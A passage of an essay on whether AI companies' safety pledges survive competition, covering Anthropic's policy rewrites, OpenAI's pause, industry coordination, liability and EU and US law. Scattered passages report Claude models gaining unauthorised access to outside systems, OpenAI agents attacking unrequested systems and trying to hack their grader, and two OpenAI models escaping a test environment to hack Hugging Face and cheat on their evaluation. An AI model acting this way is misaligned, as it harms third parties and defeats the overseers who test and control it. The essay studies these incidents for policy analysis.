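OpenAI might well have trained its models on human feedback even without an ethical motive, because the training turned a program that continued text into one that did what users asked. Such training doesn't always make a model safer, though, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

Monitoring can benefit customers too. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has found involved stolen credentials belonging to its business customers, and those customers would presumably want to know. In a quotation Anthropic chose for its announcement, one firm said the new storage arrangement let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously couldn't. A safeguard that allows new uses can bring in revenue.

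Neglecting safety also costs money and time. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It then had to investigate them, change its security practices and plan an outside review. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 entirely after the American government issued an export control order restricting access by people who were not US nationals, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. The company couldn't verify users' identities, so it had no easy way to exclude only the people covered by the order. Identity checks would have cost money and annoyed some customers, but they might have kept the model on sale for everyone the order didn't cover.

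Whether a delay for safety tests is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, how much it lowers the chance of a withdrawal, and how long a withdrawal would last. Suppose a month of extra tests lowers the chance of a two-month withdrawal from 20% to 5%. On average, the tests would save about nine days' sales (15% of two months') but lose a month's. A company that counted only its own sales would skip them. It would run the tests if they took a week, or if a withdrawal would last more than about seven months. The risk of lawsuits and lost trust would strengthen the case for testing.

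The cheapest safeguards are filters that reuse a model's own calculations and rarely block legitimate work. They account for around 1% of computing costs, so a large company can hardly blame competition for leaving them out. Safety training that also makes a model more useful may bring a net benefit. Refusals have little effect on most customers but seriously hinder specialists, and data retention was a heavy burden until Anthropic let customers keep the data themselves. Holding back a major model remains the most burdensome safeguard, and engineers can reduce that burden only by finding ways to shorten the delay.

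## Whether public commitments survive competition

A promise to hold back dangerous models is easy to keep while a company's models are harmless. When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, language models were little more than chatbots. Models have since become capable enough for such promises to matter, and companies have had to choose whether to keep or rewrite them.

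### What Anthropic promised at first

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It set capability thresholds and paired each with safeguards. A model would cross one threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic would then need filters that withstood persistent attempts at misuse, and security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model.

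If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching users to a weaker model. If that failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the danger was theft. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, and it promised to choose the quick measures that changed customers' experience least.

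A footnote in the policy already allowed an exception based on what rivals did. If another company was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In October 2024, it doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather than well. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard didn't have to protect against employees who had, or could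 request, access to the systems that process model weights.

Anthropic justified the last change by arguing that a model could help amateurs build weapons on a large scale only if many people got access to it unguarded, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply, and an outsider can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

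The policy did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop the filters it needed to meet the stricter standard, at what it calls "reasonable costs". Anthropic kept this promise at some expense, since the first version of the filters increased the computing required by almost a quarter.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

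| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons | Filters and security at the stricter standard | Protections at least as strong as those |
| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | At a minimum, security against theft by states | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, tests and published reports |
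| The safeguards aren't ready | Quick substitutes, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A promised delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |

Anthropic thus kept the safeguards it already had and could afford, but gave up the guarantee for more dangerous models, whose safeguards would cost far more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't prepare adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

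Competition is only part of Anthropic's explanation, which also describes problems the company would face even if it had no competitors. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't confidently claim they were safe, but the results didn't prove them dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. The highest level of security was also out of reach for any company alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

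Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic withdrew the guarantee before keeping it had required a pause, because it expected that it might.

An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

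The appendix contains no promise that covers a close race against a careless rival. Commercial pressure is greatest in that situation, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams are tempted to cut corners when their lead is narrow.

Under its new obligations, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete copy and comment publicly. The company also set goals for improving its safeguards, although it says they "are not hard commitments". It admits that work on them can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and hopes that making the goals public will help get the work done.

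Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under a new rule, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much the same danger.

The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after the February version, making five versions in less than five months, compared with four in the previous 29 months. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and a revision can strengthen a policy, but anyone who relies on a promise in the policy has to check that each new version still contains it.

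### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes this clause as letting the company lower its bar if a competitor releases first. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

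The last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the other company, is weaker than it sounds. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's are at 80, and a careless company releases a model with safeguards at 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet the condition. Only its own judgement about the overall danger would keep its safeguards higher. The duty to announce an adjustment is more useful, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause.

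In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It argued that some protections do society little good unless everyone has them. Security against theft is an example, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's.

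All three companies have thus made at least part of their promises depend on one another's conduct. This could strengthen the promises as well as weaken them. If each company were sure that the others would meet a standard, none could use the others as an excuse for breaking its own promises. But a company can't observe its competitors' internal practices, so it has to guess how careful they are, and it gains commercially from underestimating their care.

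### How many companies have retreated

The Future of Life Institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's July 2026 radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*. The institute is a non-profit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

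According to Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas for the AI Safety Index. Four of the nine had weakened their commitments. No company scored above C+, the grade given to Anthropic, which came first overall and in five of the six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

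The count of four companies doesn't show how many promises they weakened or by how much. The grades are experts' judgements, collected by an institute that favours slower development. They are still informative, because the companies that retreated include the top three. A company with few commitments has little to weaken, so a list of retreats can make more careful companies look worse than those that never promised much. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while weakening its commitments. When an index ranks companies against one another, a company can gain by slipping less than its competitors, which is roughly what OpenAI's clause permits.

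The index can't establish why the companies retreated. The reasons they gave are better evidence, and these concern rivals more than anyone else.

### Whether a pause by one company helps

Anthropic's defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take its place. This argument can be right, but it depends on two quantities that companies seldom mention.

Let *r* be the danger from one customer's use of the careful company's model, and *R* the danger from the same customer's use of a rival's. If the company withdraws its model and a share *d* of its customers move to the rival, the total danger falls only if

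*dR* < *r*, or *d* < *r*/*R*.

If the rival's model is three times as dangerous as the withdrawn one, the withdrawal helps as long as fewer than a third of the customers move to the rival. If the two models are equally dangerous, it helps unless every customer moves.

Both quantities are a problem for the defence. Anthropic's old pledge applied only when its own safeguards were inadequate for a dangerous model. *r* is then high, and the company can't assume that customers are much safer with it than with a competitor. Anthropic could reply that its incomplete safeguards are still better than a rival's, and it may be able to show this. *d* may be small during a short delay, because most customers can keep using the company's older models.

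The formula leaves out long-term effects. A company that stops for a year may lose its best engineers, the money for its safety research and its influence on governments. The formula also leaves out the danger of racing itself, which a pause by one company slightly reduces in Gan's model.

Critics can also point out that any company can use the defence at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can each cite a careless competitor, but they can't all be more careful than the rest. Each company also decides for itself how dangerous its rivals are, mostly without access to their safeguards. Because nobody can check the evidence, companies can use the defence to excuse retreats made for money as easily as retreats that reduced the danger.

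This is a reason to distrust the argument when a company makes it alone, and to take it more seriously when the company also accepts checks on its use. Anthropic's rule about approval by the board and the trust is one such check. The company has also pressed for the collective alternative. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work.

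Anthropic behaved better after February than its new wording required. It delayed the general release of Mythos-level abilities for about two months while it prepared a version with guardrails, and it refused the Pentagon's demands at a cost it estimates to be in the billions. A company can evidently keep its discretion and use it well, but the old pledge was meant for times when the company might not want to.

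### OpenAI's pause in August

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, gives a more dramatic account of OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026. Voss writes that cybersecurity researchers rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework, and that OpenAI stopped its largest reinforcement learning run and cut off some business customers mid-task without warning.

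The pause is credible because Axios reported it too. The rating, the size of the run and the interrupted customers rest on Voss's account, from a small news site, and deserve caution. If those details are accurate, this is the clearest case of a safety framework stopping work a company wanted to do, and OpenAI put its framework ahead of paying customers. Even without them, the pause counts against the view that companies never slow down alone, since Anthropic did not join it.

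### Twelve September

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the resignation came just before the heads of the leading companies began calling for slower development.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that four AI executives publicly backed a slowdown within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

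Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to study for such dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the dangers.

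His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators office badges, company laptops and much the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, but they would need the government's help because of antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

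Amodei said that in the second step, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also said coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plan therefore avoids the hardest test of a commitment. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't have to delay any release, and the steps that would slow it down apply only if its competitors slow down as well.

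Altman went slightly further. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said it didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

The industry also had less noble reasons to speak up about safety. American elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the House Speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their stance was "just another bid for regulatory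 capture".

### What followed by December

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) traces those talks to an essay Hassabis wrote in July.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary, like the frameworks that companies had been revising, but the companies made them together and to a president. The government's new Super Intelligence Force first met in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI and asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and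 Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

Anthropic kept its one unilateral promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work, and proposed principles for a law. He still rejected a halt, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that it could be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop".

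Much therefore depends on that belief, and the company that holds it would lose a fortune by giving it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Outsiders also can't easily test a pledge to stop if the company changes its mind. In its older pledge, Anthropic at least named abilities that a model either had or lacked, although it found even those hard to measure.

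OpenAI's direction was less consistent. In September, Altman put off the listing for the sake of safety work, but by early December the company was preparing for one again and Brockman was telling staff to weigh revenue before pursuing a project. These moves don't strictly contradict Altman's decision, because he had ruled out only a 2026 listing, but they suggest that the relief from investor pressure was temporary.

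Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress. But outsiders need some measure of a company's speed to tell whether it has slowed down.

### METR's assessment

On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A month after the calls for a slower pace, METR had found the acceleration that Amodei warned about and no sign of a slowdown.

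The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the bulk of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

That reason fits a safety motive and a profit motive equally well. If AI is becoming dangerous because companies are learning to automate research, publishing how one of them does it would speed up the race. It would also give away a trade secret shortly before the company sells shares. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell which motive mattered more, and the people inside may not have had to choose between them. Competition limited what the public could learn, but the evaluator still saw the evidence.

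METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic, concluding that the risk report the company had published in August understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The order of events doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, but the company had given access to an evaluator that publicly contradicted it while investors were reading its prospectus.

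Mills reports doubts about how independent such evaluators are, because some have close ties to the industry and the two share investors and funders. For example, Anthropic built its first policy on a framework that METR introduced. METR's published criticism is somewhat reassuring, but one case can't show how evaluators would behave if they had to recommend stopping a release.

Under the February wording, reaching the research threshold also triggers Anthropic's promises about rivals. The company would have to delay a highly capable model if no competitor were close. OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability, so Anthropic could probably argue that it has no such lead.

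### Who can overrule investors

Companies have tried to protect their commitments by limiting investors' power. Anthropic's stock market filing in October describes two such protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. According to Fortune's report on the filing, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The share's voting power ends once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

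Together these arrangements can defeat a hostile takeover or a shareholders' vote to drop a safeguard. The trust can also replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. But no outsider can overrule the founders on matters their share controls, so the protection depends on their intentions. An amendment can also change the trust's own powers.

Neither arrangement gives investors a reason to stop caring about growth. They can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, and Anthropic will need a great deal of capital. Much of its staff's wealth also depends on the share price.

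The trust is not known to have blocked a launch. The February rewrite is the best available test. Under the rules at the time, the board had to consult the trust before approving any change, so the people responsible for protecting the mission either agreed with the retreat or didn't prevent it. They may have agreed for good reasons, but a body that shares management's view of its rivals will offer little resistance when management cites those rivals.

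OpenAI's foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. The terms also require the business's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety. This is stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance profit against other aims, but the foundation and the business had nearly the same directors when the arrangement took effect, so those directors would mostly be overseeing themselves.

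An earlier version of the structure failed its best-known test in November 2023. The non-profit board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, but most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The board had all the legal power it needed, but it couldn't run the company without the staff, whose shares would have lost much of their value if the business had collapsed.

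The August pause shows that OpenAI can stop work for safety, but the company appears to have made the decision itself rather than being overruled by the foundation.

### Customers, rivals, investors and governments

Customers had little to do with the biggest retreats. They fought Anthropic over data retention, which affected them directly, and got a different safeguard within three months. They had no comparable reason to object to a pledge about weapons or runaway AI research, and Anthropic didn't cite customers when it withdrew the guarantee. Customers never asked companies to give up their commitments on catastrophic risks, but few asked companies to keep them.

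A company feels pressure from rivals because of what it expects them to do. Anthropic changed its policy because of a race it thought likely, and OpenAI wrote its clause in advance. Pressure based on expectations is hard to verify, and easier to exaggerate than a complaint from a customer who has already left.

Investors apply pressure through deadlines and valuations. Mills argues that companies that go public at valuations in the trillions will have to keep releasing better models to justify those valuations. Altman gave safety work as his reason for staying private, so he evidently thought shareholders could get in the way of it.

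Staff can also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though he is describing his own company's appeal. Companies listen to engineers because they are hard to replace, whether or not their demands favor safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used this influence to restore a chief executive whom the safety-minded board had removed.

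Governments have pushed AI companies in several directions. The Pentagon, as a customer, punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on use, while the Future of Life Institute's index found other companies reversing their bans on military work. Congress frightened the industry with the prospect of tough laws. In September, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down, then had companies sign voluntary safety commitments on the 29th. A frontier company that wanted to wait for its safeguards would therefore have to disappoint its investors, trust its rivals, and defy a president who considers speed a national interest.

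## Whether law, liability and shared standards can align profit with ethics

Waiting for a safeguard costs a company much more when its rivals don't wait than when everyone has to. People who hold the third view of markets and ethics therefore argue that better information and better rules can make the careful choice the profitable one, without customers caring more about strangers or executives accepting lower profits.

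Suppose a voice generator costs $10 a month per customer to supply, or $12 with a safeguard that prevents $4 of harm to strangers. Buyers would pay up to $15 for either version, but competition has pushed the price down to $11. A company that adds the safeguard loses $1 on every customer, and it can't charge $13 because its rivals still charge $11. If a law makes every company add the safeguard, the price can rise to $13 and people will still buy. Each company earns $1 per customer, as before, and the extra $2 each buyer pays covers a safeguard that prevents $4 of harm.

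The law wouldn't keep every product on the market. It would end sales in the earlier version of this example, where buyers would pay no more than $11. That would be no loss overall, because even the safe version cost more to make than it was worth to buyers.

Legislation is only one way to align profit with ethics. Labels and audits help buyers who can't judge a product's safety themselves, and liability makes companies pay for harm to other people. Laws can require safeguards before anyone is hurt, and an agreement between companies can slow a race that none of them can risk leaving on its own.

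### Labels that buyers can compare

In *Security Update Labels*, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested a simple remedy for buyers' ignorance about the security of internet-connected household devices. These devices stay secure only while the maker keeps repairing newly discovered flaws, and a buyer in a shop can't tell how long that will be. This is a version of the lemons problem.

One proposal is a compulsory label on which the maker promises security updates until a stated date and a fix for any reported flaw within a stated time. A maker that guarantees nothing would have to print that on the box. Under a voluntary scheme it could leave the label off, and many buyers wouldn't notice.

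More than 1,400 people then took part in a choice experiment. For a product they saw as a high security risk, the guaranteed period accounted for 31% of the listed features' combined influence on their choices, at least twice the share of any other feature. For a low-risk product, it accounted for 20%. People also preferred a fix within 10 days to one within 30.

These are stated preferences, and the percentages depend on the range of prices and features on offer. Morgner and colleagues also mention a German study in which price and brand mattered more than a label showing how long an electronic product lasts. Still, Britain has adopted part of the idea, and since April 2024 has required makers of connected consumer devices to publish how long they will provide security updates.

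Such a label can also protect people other than the buyer. In 2016, the Mirai botnet used large numbers of badly secured devices to attack internet infrastructure. A buyer who chooses a camera with five years of updates probably wants to keep burglars from watching the house, but the updates also make the camera harder to hijack for attacks on others.

Some AI safeguards would suit a label like this. A chatbot company could state how long it keeps conversations, whether its staff can read them, and how quickly it fixes reported flaws. Many people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their own assistant was trained on their conversations, so they would learn something from a label. But few buyers would pay more for a chatbot because it was labeled as having strong protection against biological weapons.

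Morgner and colleagues avoided schemes that require outside testing before a product goes on sale. Tests are slow and expensive, makers may pick the most lenient laboratory, and buyers may think a certificate covers the whole product when it covers only a few components. Anyone can check whether an update arrived by the promised date, but a claim that a model resists misuse means little without an expert test.

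### What an audit is worth to a customer

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that customers, insurers and investors will pay for such tests because uncertainty costs them money. They put the value of an AI investment at

*E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty.

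Suppose a bank expects a customer service agent to earn it $1 million, with *σ* at $600,000 and *λ* at 0.5. The agent is then worth $700,000 to the bank. If a trustworthy audit lowers *σ* to $200,000, the value rises to $900,000. Even with no interest in ethics, the bank would therefore pay up to $200,000 for the audit, or up to $200,000 more for an agent that has already passed one.

The formula also shows the idea's limits. It uses the bank's own return, and Tomei and colleagues note that it leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. An audit could therefore make the agent more valuable to the bank without making anyone else safer.

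Tomei and colleagues' case studies are mixed evidence. The video-call company Zoom was criticised for its weak encryption, then hired outside security firms and improved it. BP lost $105 billion in market value after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing it towards renewable energy. That pressure came after the disaster and didn't last. In 2025, BP sharply cut its planned spending on renewables after investors complained about the company's returns.

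Large customers can also write safety into their purchasing rules. Tomei and colleagues cite the American military, whose $916 billion budget gives suppliers a strong reason to meet its standards. But the Pentagon also used its buying power to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on how its AI could be used. The protections a powerful customer wants may not be the ones the public needs.

Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to disclose their risks in a standard form, because insurers, customers and investors all need much the same information. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

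### Lawsuits over chatbots

Liability makes a company pay for harm that its customers would ignore. In the voice generator example, leaving out the safeguard saves $2 and causes $4 of harm. If victims recover their losses with probability *q*, a company that leaves it out expects to pay $4*q*, so the safeguard is worth adding when *q* is at least one half. A pensioner who can't tell which product cloned her grandson's voice has almost no chance of recovering anything. If *q* were 10%, courts would have to award five times the actual harm to make the safeguard worth adding. They would also first have to hold the company responsible for what a fraudster did with its product.

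Families of users are in a better position because they can read the conversations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, including claims that the app's design was defective, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

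These lawsuits address a problem that better information can't solve. A lonely or deluded user may rate a harmful chatbot highly and keep paying for it, so the company gets no warning from its sales. A relative can warn the company by suing. But a settlement sets no precedent, and other companies learn little from it about how much care a court would expect.

Businesses can sue too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists a lawsuit connected with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face knows who attacked it and can estimate the damage, so it is a much greater legal threat than a thousand scattered victims of phone fraud.

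Legislators have mostly left liability to the courts. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for some harms. Newer bills in California, New York and Michigan had dropped this provision by July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the California bill that eventually passed.

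### Disasters too large to insure

Insurance can turn a distant risk into a yearly expense. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial landlords who replaced their roofs after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. An insurer could likewise charge an AI company less if it passed an outside test, which would give the company's finance director a reason to support the test.

To set a fair premium, insurers need a record of past losses and risks that don't all lead to claims at the same time. AI has little record of losses, and many of its risks are linked because thousands of businesses build on the same few models. One flaw could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

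Insurance may not be available for catastrophes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that all insurers together might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Anthropic is legally required to warn investors of such risks and has nothing obvious to gain from exaggerating this one.

A company also cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to society. But a company worth $500 billion can lose only that much, so it would pay at most $50 million a year for the safeguard, even if it were certain to be sued after the disaster. Lawsuits can therefore do a lot to prevent harm from defective chatbots but very little to prevent catastrophes, so governments have to require precautions against catastrophes in advance.

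### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The newest ban covers apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, such as a fake nude made from a girl's photograph by her classmate. A label would not have stopped the sale of these apps, because customers wanted exactly what the apps did.

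Companies that develop powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring loan applicants, but the EU postponed those rules this summer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and some from 2028.

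The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely, as FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a newer Illinois law requires outside audits, which are optional in California and New York.

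| Rules | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices | Keep prohibited systems off the market | Enforceable; the ban on sexual deepfake apps began this month |
| EU: general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models | Enforceable since 2 August |
| EU: high-risk uses | Extra checks on tools for hiring, exams, credit and similar decisions | Postponed to December 2027 or 2028 |
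| California: SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January |
| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 makes voluntary promises legally binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law binds it only to the current version. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its guarantee to pause, and didn't prevent the change.

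The penalties vary widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic earns only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 turnover will be about $50 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $1.5 billion.

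That is close to the lower of the earlier estimates of the sales Anthropic would lose by delaying all its recent models for a month. A fine reduces profit more than an equal loss of sales, because a company that sells less also spends less on computing. But a company that thought a fine was unlikely might still release early. The EU's power to restrict a model's sale is probably the stronger threat, because the lost sales would grow every month.

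### The first test of enforcement

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Supporters of frontier AI laws had warned about this sort of event for years.

State officials said a rogue AI hack fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Near misses show what could go wrong before anyone dies, but a law that requires reports only of disasters will miss most of them.

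On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny, citing a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI about the hack and Anthropic about its own models' unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents.

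A request for documents is a modest start, and Stan counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. But under a voluntary framework, no outsider has the right to reject a company's first answer.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. It recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Its list of contributors shows how small this field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

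### What privacy law did to priorities

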